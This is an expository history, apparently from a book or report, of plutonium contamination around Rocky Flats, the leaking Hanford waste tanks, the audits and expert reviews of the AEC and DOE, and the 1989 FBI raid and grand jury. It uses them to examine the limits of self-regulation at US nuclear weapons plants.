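The drums attracted no such attention. From 1958 the plant stored thousands of them, filled with contaminated cutting oil and solvent, on open ground in its southeast corner. *Estimated Exposure and Lifetime Cancer Incidence Risk from 903 Area Plutonium Releases* (Rood and Grogan, 1999) recounts that site staff noticed corrosion and leaks as early as 1962. In 1964 staff reported large-scale leakage, and the plant put up fences to keep animals from spreading the contamination. Crews removed the last drums in June 1968, leaving bare, contaminated soil, and high winds spread the contamination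 further in January 1969. In March and April, workers graded the ground for paving, raising dust plumes visible half a mile beyond the security fence. They finished covering the area with asphalt in November, and it became known as the 903 Pad. By then between 6 and 58 curies of plutonium had leaked into the soil.

Rocky Flats lies just east of the mountains, where gusts exceed 70 miles an hour on several days a year. The strongest come from the west and blow toward Denver's suburbs. The plutonium clung to grains of soil. Heavy grains bounced along the ground and soon settled, while fine dust traveled much farther. Rood and Grogan estimate that 1.4 to 15 curies of plutonium blew away on the finer particles, about 90 percent of it on six days. They based the estimate on readings from an air sampler that the plant operated just east of the drums. Those readings were generally higher from 1964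 to 1969 than in other years, so the operator had evidence of the problem in its own files.

### Martell and Poet test the soil

Edward Martell, who had observed bomb tests in the Pacific for the Army, was a radiochemist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a private institute in Boulder that relied on federal money. LeRoy Moore's *Democracy and Public Health at Rocky Flats*, which is sharply critical of the plant, says that Martell asked plant officials after the 1969 fire to test the soil outside the plant for plutonium. The officials declined, so he and a colleague, Stuart Poet, did it themselves. Their published study drew on about 80 samples from 18 sites. At some places east of the plant, the top centimeter of soil held up to 400 times as much plutonium as bomb-test fallout would have left.

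Fallout had spread plutonium over the Northern Hemisphere, so finding some near Denver did not by itself show that the plant had released it. Martell and Poet also measured strontium-90, which a nuclear explosion produces when it splits atoms. Fallout contains plutonium and strontium-90 in a fairly steady ratio, and AEC scientists used a ratio of about one unit of plutonium radioactivity to 50 of strontium-90. Plutonium from a machine shop comes without strontium-90. If a sample has 50 units of strontium-90 and 30 of plutonium, about one unit of the plutonium is from fallout and the other 29 probably came from the plant.

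The method is reliable where the excess is large, as it was just east of the plant, but weaker at a distance. Webb, a later researcher, objected that strontium and plutonium move through soil differently. If rain washes strontium out of the sampled layer faster, some of the remaining fallout plutonium will look as if it came from the plant. The objection matters most for the roughly 4 curies that Poet and Martell traced to the northwest, where wind from the plant seldom blows.

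The results also conflicted with the plant's stack monitor records, which showed total releases of only 0.038 curies from 1953 through 1968. Geesamen (1972), in *Plutonium and Public Health*, notes that the soil contained far more plutonium than releases of that size could explain. Martell wrote to Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, on January 13, 1970. In February he and Poet met officials from the plant and the state health department. The plant's representatives said the plutonium had not come from the recent fire, but more likely from the 1957 fire and the leaking drums. According to Moore, this was how the state and the public learned of both releases. On February 18 the AEC publicly named the drums as the probable source and denied that there was any reason for public health concern. It could explain the finding in about five weeks because its contractor had known since at least 1964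 that the drums were leaking.

### The AEC's own survey

The AEC sent two scientists from its Health and Safety Laboratory in New York, P. W. Krey and E. P. Hardy, to make their own measurements that same month. In their AEC report, *Plutonium in Soil Around the Rocky Flats Plant* (1970), they credited Martell with showing that the plant's plutonium was in the surrounding soil. They sampled 33 sites up to 40 miles away, digging 20 centimeters deep with coring tools or, where the ground was too rocky, with chisels and scoops.

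Krey and Hardy estimated that fallout had left about 1.5 millicuries of plutonium per square kilometer in the area. They found nearly 2,000 on company land near the plant's east fence, and 47 beside Great Western Reservoir, which supplied drinking water to Broomfield. Contamination they could clearly distinguish from fallout extended about eight miles east and southeast. Within that zone, land outside the AEC's control held 2.6 curies of plutonium from the plant. That is only about 36 grams, but it is nearly 70 times what the stack monitors had registered in 16 years.

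The AEC's scientists concluded that most of the plutonium had come from the leaking drums rather than from a fire. They ruled out the 1969 fire as the main source because the wind that day had blown in almost the opposite direction from the contamination, and some of the plutonium had already sunk 13 centimeters into the ground. They could not rule out the 1957 fire from the wind records. But burning plutonium produces extremely fine particles, which should have drifted a long way, and the levels in the soil fell steeply with distance. That pattern fitted coarse, oily soil blowing off the drum field. Martell had been looking for traces of the 1969 fire, but most of the plutonium he found came from a leak he had not known about. Later studies have supported the AEC on this point.

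The two groups also roughly agreed on the amount of plutonium. Poet and Martell estimated 11 curies in all, or about 7 without the disputed plutonium to the northwest. Krey and Hardy thought up to 5.8 curies might lie outside AEC land if they included faint contamination farther away. They admitted that this figure depended heavily on a single 1965 soil sample used to estimate the fallout level.

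The two sides disagreed mainly about the danger, and this affected how deep they dug. A 20-centimeter sample captures nearly all the plutonium that has fallen on a spot, so it works well for estimating the total. But it mixes the surface soil with cleaner soil from below. Martell cared about the top centimeter because the wind can lift it and people can inhale it. He argued that a plutonium particle lodged in the lung exposes the cells around it to intense radiation, and that averaging the radiation over the whole organ hides this. Neither survey could show how many people, if any, would fall ill.

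### Carl Johnson and the state limit

In January 1973 Colorado adopted what Moore describes as the first limit anywhere on plutonium in soil. The limit was 0.2 atomic decays per minute per gram of soil, and the state considered land that exceeded it unfit for homes or businesses. Less than two months later the state raised the limit tenfold, to 2.0. It also let developers build on land that exceeded the new limit if they took special measures, such as plowing the plutonium under.

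Moore thinks the change made the rule ineffective. But land that the plant never contaminated could have failed the original limit of 0.2 decays per minute per gram. Later surveys found that fallout alone gives Colorado soil about 0.1, and at least one sample that scientists classed as background exceeded 0.2. This is a reason for a somewhat higher limit, but it hardly justifies plowing the plutonium under, since a gardener or a builder could bring it back up.

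Later in 1973, Carl Johnson became health director of Jefferson County, which includes Rocky Flats. In December 1974 a county commissioner asked him about a proposed housing development just east of the plant. The state had approved it on condition that the developer plow the land, although some of the soil had up to seven times the permitted level of plutonium. Johnson and two soil scientists from the U.S. Geological Survey brushed up loose surface dust and separated the particles no larger than five thousandths of a millimeter, which people can breathe into their lungs. Laboratories at the plant and at the state health department analyzed the samples. On average, the dust contained 44 times as much plutonium per gram as earlier surveys had found in whole soil at the same places. The county commissioners vetoed the development in September 1975.

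Johnson then proposed that the state apply its limit to breathable dust, because sand and gravel, which nobody inhales, dilute the reading. Officials at the state health department, EPA, the federal energy agency and Rockwell criticized his method. Moore says the main parties had accepted the sampling plan beforehand and objected only when they saw the results. The two laboratories refused to analyze any more of his samples.

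Johnson's reasoning about dilution was sound, but the factor of 44 does not mean that he found 44 times as much plutonium on the land. Plutonium from any source clings to fine particles. By Johnson's own figures, dust from a control site far from the plant had more than five times the concentration that he took as background for whole soil. A limit of 2.0 for dust would therefore have been much stricter than 2.0 for soil, and the state would have needed evidence on how much dust people inhale to decide whether it was right. The state's land use commission asked Karl Morgan, a leading authority on radiation limits, to judge the dispute. Morgan sided with Johnson, but the state kept its method.

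The health department divided the land into large sectors, mixed 25 samples from each, and measured the mixture. This method gives a fair average for the sector, but it cannot locate a small patch with a very high level.

### What outside detection depended on

Soil measurements could detect the contamination around Rocky Flats because the plutonium was long-lived, had a distinctive signature and had spread beyond the site. If the drums had leaked short-lived iodine-131 instead, Martell would have found nothing, because the last drums were removed almost a year before he became interested.

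He also needed access to the contaminated land, which in 1970 anyone could enter with the landowner's permission. Four years later the government added 4,550 acres to the site, which more than tripled its size and moved the eastern boundary to Indiana Street. This created a buffer between the plant and its neighbors, but it also put some of the most contaminated soil off limits to anyone who wanted to repeat the survey.

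Collecting soil took little more than a scoop, but extracting the plutonium with acid and counting its alpha particles by energy required a radiochemistry laboratory, though not a weapons laboratory. By the later 1970s, according to *Transuranium Elements Around the Rocky Flats Plant*, even private housing developers had produced estimates. Ordinary residents could not do the analysis themselves, so in 1972 volunteers collected dirt from yards east of the plant, took it to election meetings and asked candidates for Congress to get it tested.

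The choice of measurement mattered as much as the equipment. When Dow surveyed the soil in 1952, it counted all alpha particles together, including those from natural uranium, thorium and radium. The company's surveyors concluded that they could not detect an increase of less than about 5 decays per minute per gram, which is roughly 50 times the fallout level and more than twice the limit Colorado later adopted. An operator acting in good faith could run such a survey for years and miss the plutonium. Rope and colleagues found that after the 1969 fire the plant expanded its monitoring to include soil and tests for plutonium itself. Martell's findings probably contributed, though the fire alone might have been enough.

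Martell and Johnson were also free to publish, but neither was fully independent. At the February 1970 meeting, a senior AEC official said he would raise the matter with the National Science Foundation, which funded Martell's institute. Martell lost his laboratory in the early 1980s. Moore suggests a connection but offers no direct evidence, and the AEC had been abolished years earlier. Johnson's case is clearer. In May 1981 the county board of health voted three to two that he must resign or be fired. The board's president, who had often opposed his work on Rocky Flats, owned 20 acres within a mile of the plant. Johnson therefore faced pressure from local people with an interest in land values as well as from the agencies he had criticized.

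### What the soil could not show

The owner of the land where Johnson had stopped the housing sued the government and its contractors in 1975, and his lawyers obtained internal documents about the 1957 fire. According to Moore, Johnson learned from them that the plant had not changed its 620 main exhaust filters since production began more than four years earlier, so they were caked with plutonium when they burned. The documents also showed that the stack monitors did not work for a week after the fire started, and that the plant resumed production before restoring either the monitors or the filters. On the first day the monitors worked again, emissions were 16,000 times the plant's guideline. Soil samples could not have revealed any of this. When the parties settled in 1984, the court sealed the documents.

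Johnson's group also looked for cesium-137 and found it at several places outside the plant, in two cases at about 30 times the background level. Because splitting atoms produces cesium, Johnson suspected that an accidental chain reaction had occurred during the 1957 fire. The state replied that nobody had proved the cesium came from Rocky Flats. Bomb tests had scattered cesium too, so again the soil measurements could not show whether he was right.

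The 1969 fire left almost no plutonium outside, but it could have become the worst accident in the plant's history. It burned in a storage area that held about 1.4 metric tons of plutonium, and it badly damaged the roof. The plant had not built fire suppression into its gloveboxes, despite recommendations after the 1957 fire. An outsider would have had to inspect the building to discover this before the fire.

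## What auditors and expert panels found

Some people outside the AEC's management could see inside the plants. The AEC appointed scientific advisers and invited panels from the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, and Congress's auditors at GAO could examine its records. The history of Hanford's waste tanks suggests that self-regulation failed despite warnings from such reviewers. From the late 1950s, they repeatedly told the agency that the tanks were only a stopgap. Its officials usually agreed, but no reviewer could order them to act.

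### The AEC's advisers in 1948

In October 1948, members of an AEC advisory committee knew enough about Hanford's radiation releases to worry about workers' health, but they decided not to recommend closing the plant temporarily. The public learned of the meeting 41 years later from a Senate committee under John Glenn, according to The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989). Also in 1948, the AEC's Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine rejected a recommendation from Oak Ridge officials to tell retiring workers if they had received too much radiation, according to The Washington Post.

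The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also studied waste. In October 1948, an internal committee finished *Liquid Process Waste Reclamation and Disposal*, which covered sites from Hanford to Los Alamos. But that same year the agency decided to let each site handle waste in its own way, and Hanford put the worst of its waste in tanks.

### How the tanks worked and failed

Between 1943 and 1964, Hanford's contractors built 149 single-shell tanks. *Hanford Single-Shell Tank Leak Causes and Locations* (Girardot and Harlow, 2014) describes the twelve large tanks of T Farm, one of the first groups. Each is 75 feet across and holds 530,000 gallons. A foot of reinforced concrete gives it strength, a quarter-inch steel liner holds the liquid, and several feet of soil cover the dome. The tanks stand in rows of three, and when one fills, it overflows into the next in its row.

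If the liner of a single-shell tank fails, only concrete and soil are left to contain the liquid. In a double-shell tank, leaked liquid collects between the two walls, and operators can pump it back. Hanford had only three double-shell tanks by mid-1974, according to GAO's December 1974 audit, *Isolating High-Level Radioactive Waste From The Environment*.

Engineers still cannot say exactly why the liners failed. Girardot and Harlow examined design, construction, heat and corrosion for the two T Farm tanks that they treated as leakers, and no single factor stood out. The steel bottoms of all twelve tanks had buckled during construction in 1944, and the builders had to replace them. This may have contributed to the failures, but the sound tanks had the same repair. It was therefore hard to predict which tank would leak next. GAO's auditors concluded in *Observations Concerning The Management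 Of High-level Radioactive Waste Material* (1968) that nobody had a valid basis for estimating how long the tanks would last. Some of the waste was radioactive enough to boil from its own heat. Hanford's contractor expected the 20 tanks built for this waste to last 20 years at most and perhaps only 10 to 15, and 11 of them had already been in use for at least ten.

Operators checked for leaks by measuring the depth of the liquid and comparing it with the last reading. In a tank 75 feet across, a fall of one inch means a loss of about 2,750 gallons, so a slow leak takes time to show up. They also lowered radiation detectors into drywells, which are holes in the soil around the tanks. The detectors can find a leak only if the waste gets close enough to a well. Drywell surveys up to 1998 apparently missed the leak that lowered the liquid level in tank T-111.

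### Experts who called the tanks temporary

In the 1950s the AEC asked the National Academy of Sciences where in the United States it could permanently dispose of high-level waste. A committee of geologists and geophysicists replied in the Academy's 1957 *Report on Disposal of Radioactive Waste on Land*, which described the unsolved problems and the research needed to solve them.

The Joint Committee then held public hearings on waste in early 1959. It reported a consensus that tanks were "not an ultimate solution", though waste might stay in them for two to ten years before final disposal. It also described the waste as safely contained for the time being. According to later AEC figures, Hanford had detected two leaks totaling 70,000 gallons the year before. It is unclear whether the committee knew about them.

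Hanford's own planners were more relaxed. In *Waste Management Program*, from the early 1960s, they judged that the plant could continue its practices "almost indefinitely" as long as it moved the waste to new tanks before the old ones failed. The plant was not meeting that condition, since five tank leaks had already occurred by the end of 1960.

A later Academy panel was much harsher. In 1966, the AEC had asked it to survey waste research at the four main plants that stored the waste. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *A Question of Mission* (2024), the panel found that each plant used different standards and even defined high-level waste differently. It considered all four sites geologically poor and suggested that the AEC start over in better places. The AEC did not publish the report.

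The Academy report became public because of the 1969 fire at Rocky Flats. The plant sent debris from the fire to the AEC's reactor testing station in Idaho for burial. Robert Erkins, who ran a trout farm on spring water from the aquifer beneath the station, heard about the burials from a customer and wrote to the governor and to newspapers across the state. The station's manager told the press there was no basis for alarm, "ever". Senator Frank Church of Idaho took up the matter, learned of the report, demanded a copy and printed it in the *Congressional Record*.

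Seaborg, still the AEC's chairman, said the panel had gone "beyond its purpose" by commenting on how the plants operated. He had reason to question its evidence, because the panel had not visited Hanford or the Idaho site before writing, and when it later examined both, it told the AEC that neither was creating a hazard. According to Idaho National Laboratory, four federal agencies that Church asked to study the Idaho site also found no problems and expected none, though they wanted better monitoring and recommended storing plutonium waste so that workers could retrieve it. But the AEC could have published the report in 1966 with its objections. By withholding it, the agency led many people in Idaho to assume that the panel had been right.

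Idaho's governor also set up a task force, which had neither the money nor the analysts to make its own measurements. All its data came from the AEC and the U.S. Geological Survey, both of which said there was no problem. The task force's staff assumed that if there were a hazard, the AEC would not release the evidence.

### The secret audit of 1968

For its 1968 audit of the tanks, by contrast, GAO could see classified records, but almost nobody could read its report. GAO marked the report Secret Restricted Data and sent it to the Joint Committee, whose executive director had requested the audit. Apart from copies for the AEC, GAO planned to give it to no one else unless the committee's chairman agreed or announced its contents himself.

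The auditors reported that 10 of Hanford's 149 single-shell tanks had leaked between 1958 and 1965, losing about 227,400 gallons. The AEC told them that the soil had trapped the waste within about ten feet of the tanks, some 200 feet above the groundwater. The auditors attributed this finding to the AEC because they had no measurements of their own.

They also found that the AEC had no standard for how much spare tank space a site needed in an emergency. Its plants generally kept one spare tank, or the equivalent, for each group of tanks. An agreement with the state required the only commercial company storing such waste, at West Valley, New York, to keep one spare for every three carbon steel tanks. GAO noted the difference but declined to say whether New York's rule was reasonable, because that called for technical judgment.

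GAO's auditors concluded that the AEC needed to work harder to get the waste out of liquid form. The AEC's production division had cut its research spending on high-level waste from $2.3 million in 1964 to about $1.3 million in 1968. GAO suggested putting one senior office in charge of waste. It also suggested replacing the several reviews that the AEC was arranging with a single one, because each group would depend on the same data. The AEC agreed that the problem deserved priority and created a waste division in May 1970, but it kept the separate reviews.

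In January 1971 GAO reported to the Joint Committee again and found that divided responsibility was still slowing the work. It recommended an overall plan, which the AEC then wrote. The new division took charge of policy and long-term storage, but the production division, which made the waste, kept control of the liquid in the tanks.

### The leak from tank T-106

Around April 20, 1973, tank T-106 in T Farm began to leak. The contractor, the Atlantic Richfield Hanford Company, confirmed the leak on June 8, after about 115,000 gallons had escaped, enough to lower the liquid in a tank of that size by about three and a half feet. The leaked waste contained 40,000 curies of cesium-137 and 14,000 of strontium-90. *Status of liquid waste leaked from the 241-T-106 tank* lists another 297,000 curies of other fission products, which had half-lives under five years. The AEC reported that none of the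 waste had moved far enough to endanger anyone.

Workers had measured the level in the tank every week. The area supervisor did not review the readings because, he said, he and many of his staff had taken on extra duties. The AEC's investigators calculated that if someone had recognized the leak as early as possible, the tank would have lost only 26,700 to 37,600 gallons. The contractor already had evidence of the leak in its own records and did not need an outside expert to provide it.

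Limited funding may have contributed to the delay. In April 1972 the contractor asked for $37.9 million for the coming year's operations. The AEC held it to the $32.8 million that Congress had approved, then agreed to let it cut staff and postpone a quality assurance program that would have cost less than $100,000. The AEC's investigators later found that the program's absence had contributed to the delay. GAO's 1974 audit noted a large cut in the tank surveillance staff just before the leak but could not establish whether funding limits had caused the delay. An outside regulator could have made the program a condition of using the tanks, but at Hanford the AEC both paid for safety checks and decided whether the plant could do without them.

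The leak received national attention, and the response was much faster than after the secret audits. Hanford received an extra $30 million for storing and solidifying waste. The contractor raised its surveillance staff to as many as 52 people and began reading tank levels three times a day instead of once a week. Some improvement was already under way, since the contractor had started installing automatic monitors in about February 1973. The next three leaks were each 2,500 gallons or less.

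GAO made its 1974 audit public the day it was issued. Near the end of their fieldwork, the auditors learned that the AEC had just identified 30 more small tanks at Hanford. None had been monitored for at least two or three years, and three had not been monitored since 1949. AEC officials could not explain why the tanks had been left off the list. GAO had reviewed Hanford's waste twice before, but auditors who start from an agency's inventory are unlikely to find tanks that are missing from it.

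The same audit contains good evidence that self-regulation doesn't explain everything. The AEC also regulated itself at Idaho and at Savannah River, its plant in South Carolina, and both did far better. Idaho's tanks had never leaked. Eight tanks had leaked at Savannah River, but waste had escaped the outer containment only once, and both sites had alarms or were finishing them. Hanford was older, and its builders had put production first. The AEC also trusted the dry soil there so much that from 1956 to 1958 it deliberately discharged about 31 million gallons of tank waste into the ground, after removing most of the strontium and cesium. The shallow water table at Savannah River gave the AEC a strong reason to be more careful there.

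GAO's 1974 audit made no recommendations, though Hanford was still missing its deadlines. In 1968 the AEC hoped to solidify nearly all of the waste there by 1974. By 1971 it had moved the target to the end of 1975, and by 1974 to the end of 1976, with the last of the liquid to follow in 1982.

### When the auditors' figures were wrong

In July 1988 GAO asked DOE how much waste had leaked from the single-shell tanks. Westinghouse, by then the contractor, answered in May 1989 that 66 tanks had leaked or probably leaked, losing about 750,000 gallons in all. GAO published the figure. Westinghouse had taken the estimates for 39 of the tanks from earlier studies and calculated those for eight more from falling liquid levels. It had no reliable readings for the other 19, so it assumed they had leaked about as much as other tanks of their size.

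GAO's *Hanford Single-Shell Tank Leaks Greater Than Estimated* (1991) explains how its auditors came to be given an estimate of 5,000 gallons for the leak from one tank, 105-A. During the 1970s operators had sprayed up to a million gallons of cooling water into the tank, which they already knew was leaking. In 1989 a Westinghouse safety reviewer found records suggesting that more than 500,000 gallons of this water had gone into the soil. Her note on the draft began, "Don't sign." Her colleagues had a deadline, so they kept the 5,000-gallon figure and added a footnote saying that some cooling water had leaked, without giving an amount. She did not sign the review form, but another reviewer did.

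Westinghouse defended itself by saying that earlier studies had always left out cooling water because it was clean when it went in. This habit was probably honest, but water that runs through a leaking tank of radioactive sludge can carry some of the sludge with it, as the company later accepted. A lawyer for Washington State told GAO that state rules treated such water as hazardous waste. The state had received authority over hazardous waste at Hanford in 1987 under RCRA, so for the first time someone other than the operator was defining what counted as a leak. The state learned about the cooling water in September 1990, and Glenn's committee then asked GAO to investigate.

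GAO found that a file on the tank and some other papers had disappeared, but it found no evidence of a cover-up. By 1991 DOE estimated that 105-A had lost between 50,000 and 800,000 gallons of water. At the upper end, this one tank could have leaked more than GAO had reported for all 66. Westinghouse hired an engineering firm, Ebasco Services, to review the records, and Ebasco began with this tank in *Tank 241-A-105 Leak Assessment* (1991).

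The official totals rose with almost every review:

| Year of GAO report | Leaks at Hanford | Gallons lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 10 tanks | 227,400 |
| 1974 | 18 leaks | 429,400 |
| 1989 | 66 tanks, known or assumed | About 750,000 |
| 1991 | 66 tanks, known or assumed | About 750,000, plus 50,000 to 800,000 of cooling water from tank 105-A |

Some of the rise came from new leaks and some from better counting. The older figures were also uncertain. The ten leaks that the 1974 audit lists for 1958 to 1965 total 208,400 gallons, 19,000 fewer than GAO reported in 1968 for the same period. None of these totals includes the waste that Hanford deliberately poured into the ground.

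DOE had trouble estimating the risks from explosions as well as from leaks. The main finding of an October 1990 GAO audit is its title, *Consequences of Explosion of Hanford's Single-Shell Tanks Are Understated*. By 1993, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste*, 53 of Hanford's tanks held potentially explosive waste or had other safety problems.

The remedy has taken far longer than anyone predicted in 1968. Hanford stopped adding waste to the single-shell tanks in 1980 and later pumped out much of the liquid, but Northwest Public Broadcasting's *Hanford Tank With Radioactive Waste Has A Leak* (2021) describes a tank from the 1940s that was still leaking about 3.5 gallons a day. Work on a plant to treat the high-level waste stalled in 2012 and resumed in 2022, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024). Self-regulation doesn't explain all of this delay, since Washington State has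 had authority over the tanks for much of the time and the chemistry is very difficult. But it allowed the waste to pile up for decades before anyone had a way to treat it.

### The whole complex, 1989 to 1991

By the late 1980s reviewers were looking beyond Hanford. GAO's April 1989 testimony *Environmental Protection* estimated that cleaning up the complex would cost $35 billion to $65 billion. DOE had no detailed cleanup plans, and about 60 percent of the money it wanted for environmental problems in 1990 was for studies.

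That year Energy Secretary James Watkins began sending inspection groups called Tiger Teams to check environmental, safety and health practices at DOE's sites. He blamed the need for them on "a 40-year culture cloaked in secrecy" and devoted to production. But the Tiger Teams worked for DOE, so any stricter oversight they brought was still self-regulation, which a later secretary could loosen.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, conducted the broadest review at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Complex Cleanup* (1991) reported evidence of contaminated air, water, soil or wildlife at "most, if not all" of the weapons sites. OTA could not say which sites were most dangerous, because the data did not exist and even the Department of Energy (DOE) had not produced a credible assessment. DOE maintained that the contamination posed no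 imminent threat to public health. OTA thought this might be true but found that DOE had not supported the claim with scientific evidence.

OTA named decades of self-regulation without independent oversight as one of several causes of the contamination, along with industrial processes that inevitably make waste, the urgency of weapons production, and ignorance of what the waste would do. It cautioned that many of the problems resembled those at private factories, and that the national program for cleaning up private sites had not given DOE a successful model to follow. These findings weaken any argument that blames secrecy or self-regulation on the evidence of contamination alone. Chemical companies without a secret mission or their own nuclear law had also poisoned groundwater, although for much of the period they too had worked with little outside control over their waste. The contrast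 is clearer after 1976, when private companies had to obey RCRA and DOE claimed to be exempt.

OTA recommended replacing self-regulation with independent regulation wherever feasible. For radioactive waste, it proposed that Congress give enforcement powers to the NRC, EPA or a new commission. It also wanted people outside DOE to conduct health studies, and each site to have an advisory board with its own technical staff. On worker safety, a later OTA study found that DOE was the only federal agency exempt from regulation by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), according to High Country News' *Workers need protection*. DOE and its contractors were therefore supposed to enforce OSHA's standards on themselves.

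## The 1989 raid on Rocky Flats and the criminal case

Unlike the auditors and advisers who could report on weapons plants, the FBI could obtain a search warrant. On June 6, 1989, its agents searched Rocky Flats in the Justice Department's first criminal investigation of such a plant. The case ended almost three years later, when Rockwell, the contractor, pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine. Prosecutors charged no individuals. The evidence shows in unusual detail how DOE supervised a contractor from day to day.

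### From the state's files to the search warrant

RCRA requires a permit for any plant that stores, treats or disposes of hazardous waste. In Colorado the state health department handled the applications, so DOE and Rockwell had to describe their waste to it. According to the report of Federal District Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), evidence in the department's files prompted the FBI to open its investigation in May 1987. Both the contents and the omissions of the detailed permit application that DOE and Rockwell had submitted indicated that they were breaking the law, but state officials did nothing about it.

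In December 1988 the FBI flew light aircraft over the plant at night, and agents came to suspect that Rockwell was secretly running the incinerator in Building 771, where the plant recovered plutonium from scrap. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* describes another early suspicion, that operators hid polluted water by dumping it on the ground at night. The flights later attracted more attention, but the grand jury wrote that the FBI relied mainly on the permit application and other documents that DOE and Rockwell had filed with the state to show probable cause for a warrant.

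A few agents entered the plant on the pretext of reporting an eco-terrorism threat and stalled while the main force arrived, according to NTI's *When the FBI Raided a U.S. Nuclear Facility*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Plant Target of Federal Raid* reported nearly 100 agents from the FBI and EPA, all in protective clothing. They took 135 boxes of records from the plant and another 49 from DOE's offices in Albuquerque, Exchange Monitor reports. Governor Roy Romer, who had toured the plant twice and believed it had corrected its past mistakes, learned of the raid that afternoon. The Justice Department said the search did not endanger national security because agents were looking for evidence about waste, not about how the plant made weapons.

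The raid does not appear to have found the plutonium in the plant's ventilation ducts, although NTI also claims that it uncovered 62 pounds hidden there. An Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1990) dates the discovery to early 1990, when a new contractor, EG&G, was running the plant. Officials told the AP that the plutonium had built up over many years because filters sometimes failed and workers sometimes removed clogged ones, which is careless but different from hiding plutonium. The grand jury listed the ducts among the subjects it had not investigated.

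The main concern about the ducts was that enough plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction. EG&G's scientists thought that in the worst case this could kill someone within ten feet. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a new federal advisory body, asked DOE in its *Recommendation to the Secretary of Energy* (1990) for a written program to deal with the buildup before plutonium work resumed.

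### The grand jury and its report

On August 1, 1989, a federal court in Denver convened a special grand jury of 23 Colorado residents. A grand jury meets in secret and decides, without hearing from defense lawyers, whether the evidence justifies criminal charges. Over about two years, the lead prosecutor, Ken Fimberg, presented 110 witnesses and more than 2,000 exhibits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (1993).

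The jurors finished their own report in February 1992, without help from the prosecutors, and 19 of them signed it. Judge Sherman Finesilver sealed it, then released an edited version in January 1993. The full text now in circulation is unofficial and includes passages the judge withheld. Finesilver ruled that the evidence did not adequately support the report, and the prosecutors told the jurors that no evidence supported some of their statements. Even Edith Holleman, counsel for a congressional subcommittee that sided with the jurors, thought the report "was not publishable".

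The jurors' conclusions about who committed crimes should therefore be treated with caution. Their descriptions of office routine are more reliable, because the jurors heard sworn testimony from the people involved. Prosecutors and GAO auditors independently confirmed several of these descriptions.

### DOE's changing arguments about RCRA

In December 1983 DOE's general counsel repeated the department's claim that RCRA did not apply to weapons plants. After DOE lost *LEAF v. Hodel*, it argued that mixed waste was still exempt because the Atomic Energy Act gave DOE sole authority over any material containing anything radioactive. At a plutonium plant, this argument kept regulators from overseeing much of the waste. Special Grand Jury 89-2 found that DOE and Rockwell used it to refuse inspections, and that they left mixed waste out of the permit application they filed in November 1985.

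The state told DOE that the application was deficient. The state also threatened to close the plant, according to federal judge Lewis Babcock in *Sierra Club v. United States Department of Energy* (1990). In July 1986 DOE agreed that EPA and the state could regulate low-level mixed waste at Rocky Flats, but not mixed waste with higher concentrations of plutonium and similar elements. DOE gave up that exception in its mixed-waste rule of May 1987.

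That summer the lawyers for DOE and Rockwell at the plant found another argument. A federal appeals court had just ruled, in a case brought by the mining industry, that material passing continuously from one stage of manufacturing to the next is not waste, because nobody has discarded it. The lawyers applied this ruling to the plant's "residues", contaminated materials it kept on the theory that it would someday recover their plutonium. In October 1987 DOE filed a revised application that did not mention the residues. DOE refused to tell the state how many barrels of residues there were, how long they had been there or what chemicals they contained.

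At the time of the raid, the plant had about 4,500 drums of residue, some of which had been in "temporary" storage for more than 20 years. The jurors reported that most of the drums had rusted at the bottom and that drums in one room blocked the emergency exits.

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in April 1990 Babcock ruled that the residues were hazardous waste. The plant stored its contaminated trash, burned it and kept the ash for possible later recovery, whereas the process in the mining case was continuous. By then DOE no longer disputed this. It asked Babcock to wait while it negotiated with Colorado under an agreement that set no deadline for compliance, and he declined. In August 1991 the court held that DOE had broken the law by storing the residues without a permit, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991).

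DOE had some excuse for its position on mixed waste, since EPA did not formally announce that RCRA covered such waste until July 1986. But Congress had provided a lawful way to put weapons production first, by letting the President exempt a federal plant from RCRA in the interest of national security. The jurors found that DOE never asked for an exemption. A request would have required DOE to admit that the law applied and the President to take responsibility for setting it aside. DOE instead relied on its own lawyers' reading of the law, which let it operate as if the plant were exempt without anyone outside the department agreeing.

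### The incinerator

Workers in Building 771 burned plutonium-contaminated rags, paper wipes, solvents and other trash, reducing its volume by up to 90 percent. Officially, they did this to recover plutonium from the ash, which let DOE argue that the incinerator was production equipment and needed no RCRA permit. If its purpose was to dispose of trash, it did need a permit. Special Grand Jury 89-2 found that DOE knew the incinerator could not meet the standards.

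The jurors wrote that no workable method of recovering plutonium from the ash had ever existed. Dow had spent $50 million on an attempt in 1971 and given up. According to the Los Angeles Times, prosecutors wrote in their sentencing memorandum that the incinerator had recovered no plutonium since at least 1980. Babcock assumed in his ruling that the plant did recover it, and the jurors complained that Rockwell had misled him.

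In November 1985, DOE's acting manager and Rockwell's manager signed a permit application stating that the incinerator did not burn hazardous waste. DOE's plant manager had been in the job for less than a week when he signed that year's application, and he had not read any of it.

The jurors concluded that the regulators had no reason to know the statement was false. But Babcock cites an April 1980 environmental impact statement in which DOE admitted burning several solvents, including carbon tetrachloride, in Building 771. The regulators could have caught the contradiction by comparing DOE's documents.

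### Pondcrete

For years the plant had evaporated liquid waste in open ponds, some of which leaked into the groundwater. In 1986 Rockwell began to clean them out. It mixed the sludge with cement and poured it into cardboard boxes with plastic liners, where it was supposed to harden into blocks of up to 1,800 pounds, called pondcrete. DOE planned to bury the blocks at its Nevada Test Site.

About 2,000 blocks had gone to Nevada by September 1986, when DOE found solvents in the sludge. The solvents made the blocks mixed waste, which no site in the country had a permit to dispose of. Rockwell kept making them. GAO's *Problems With Cleaning Up the Solar Ponds at Rocky Flats* (1991) reports that by May 1988 Rockwell had put more than 16,600 blocks on outdoor asphalt pads.

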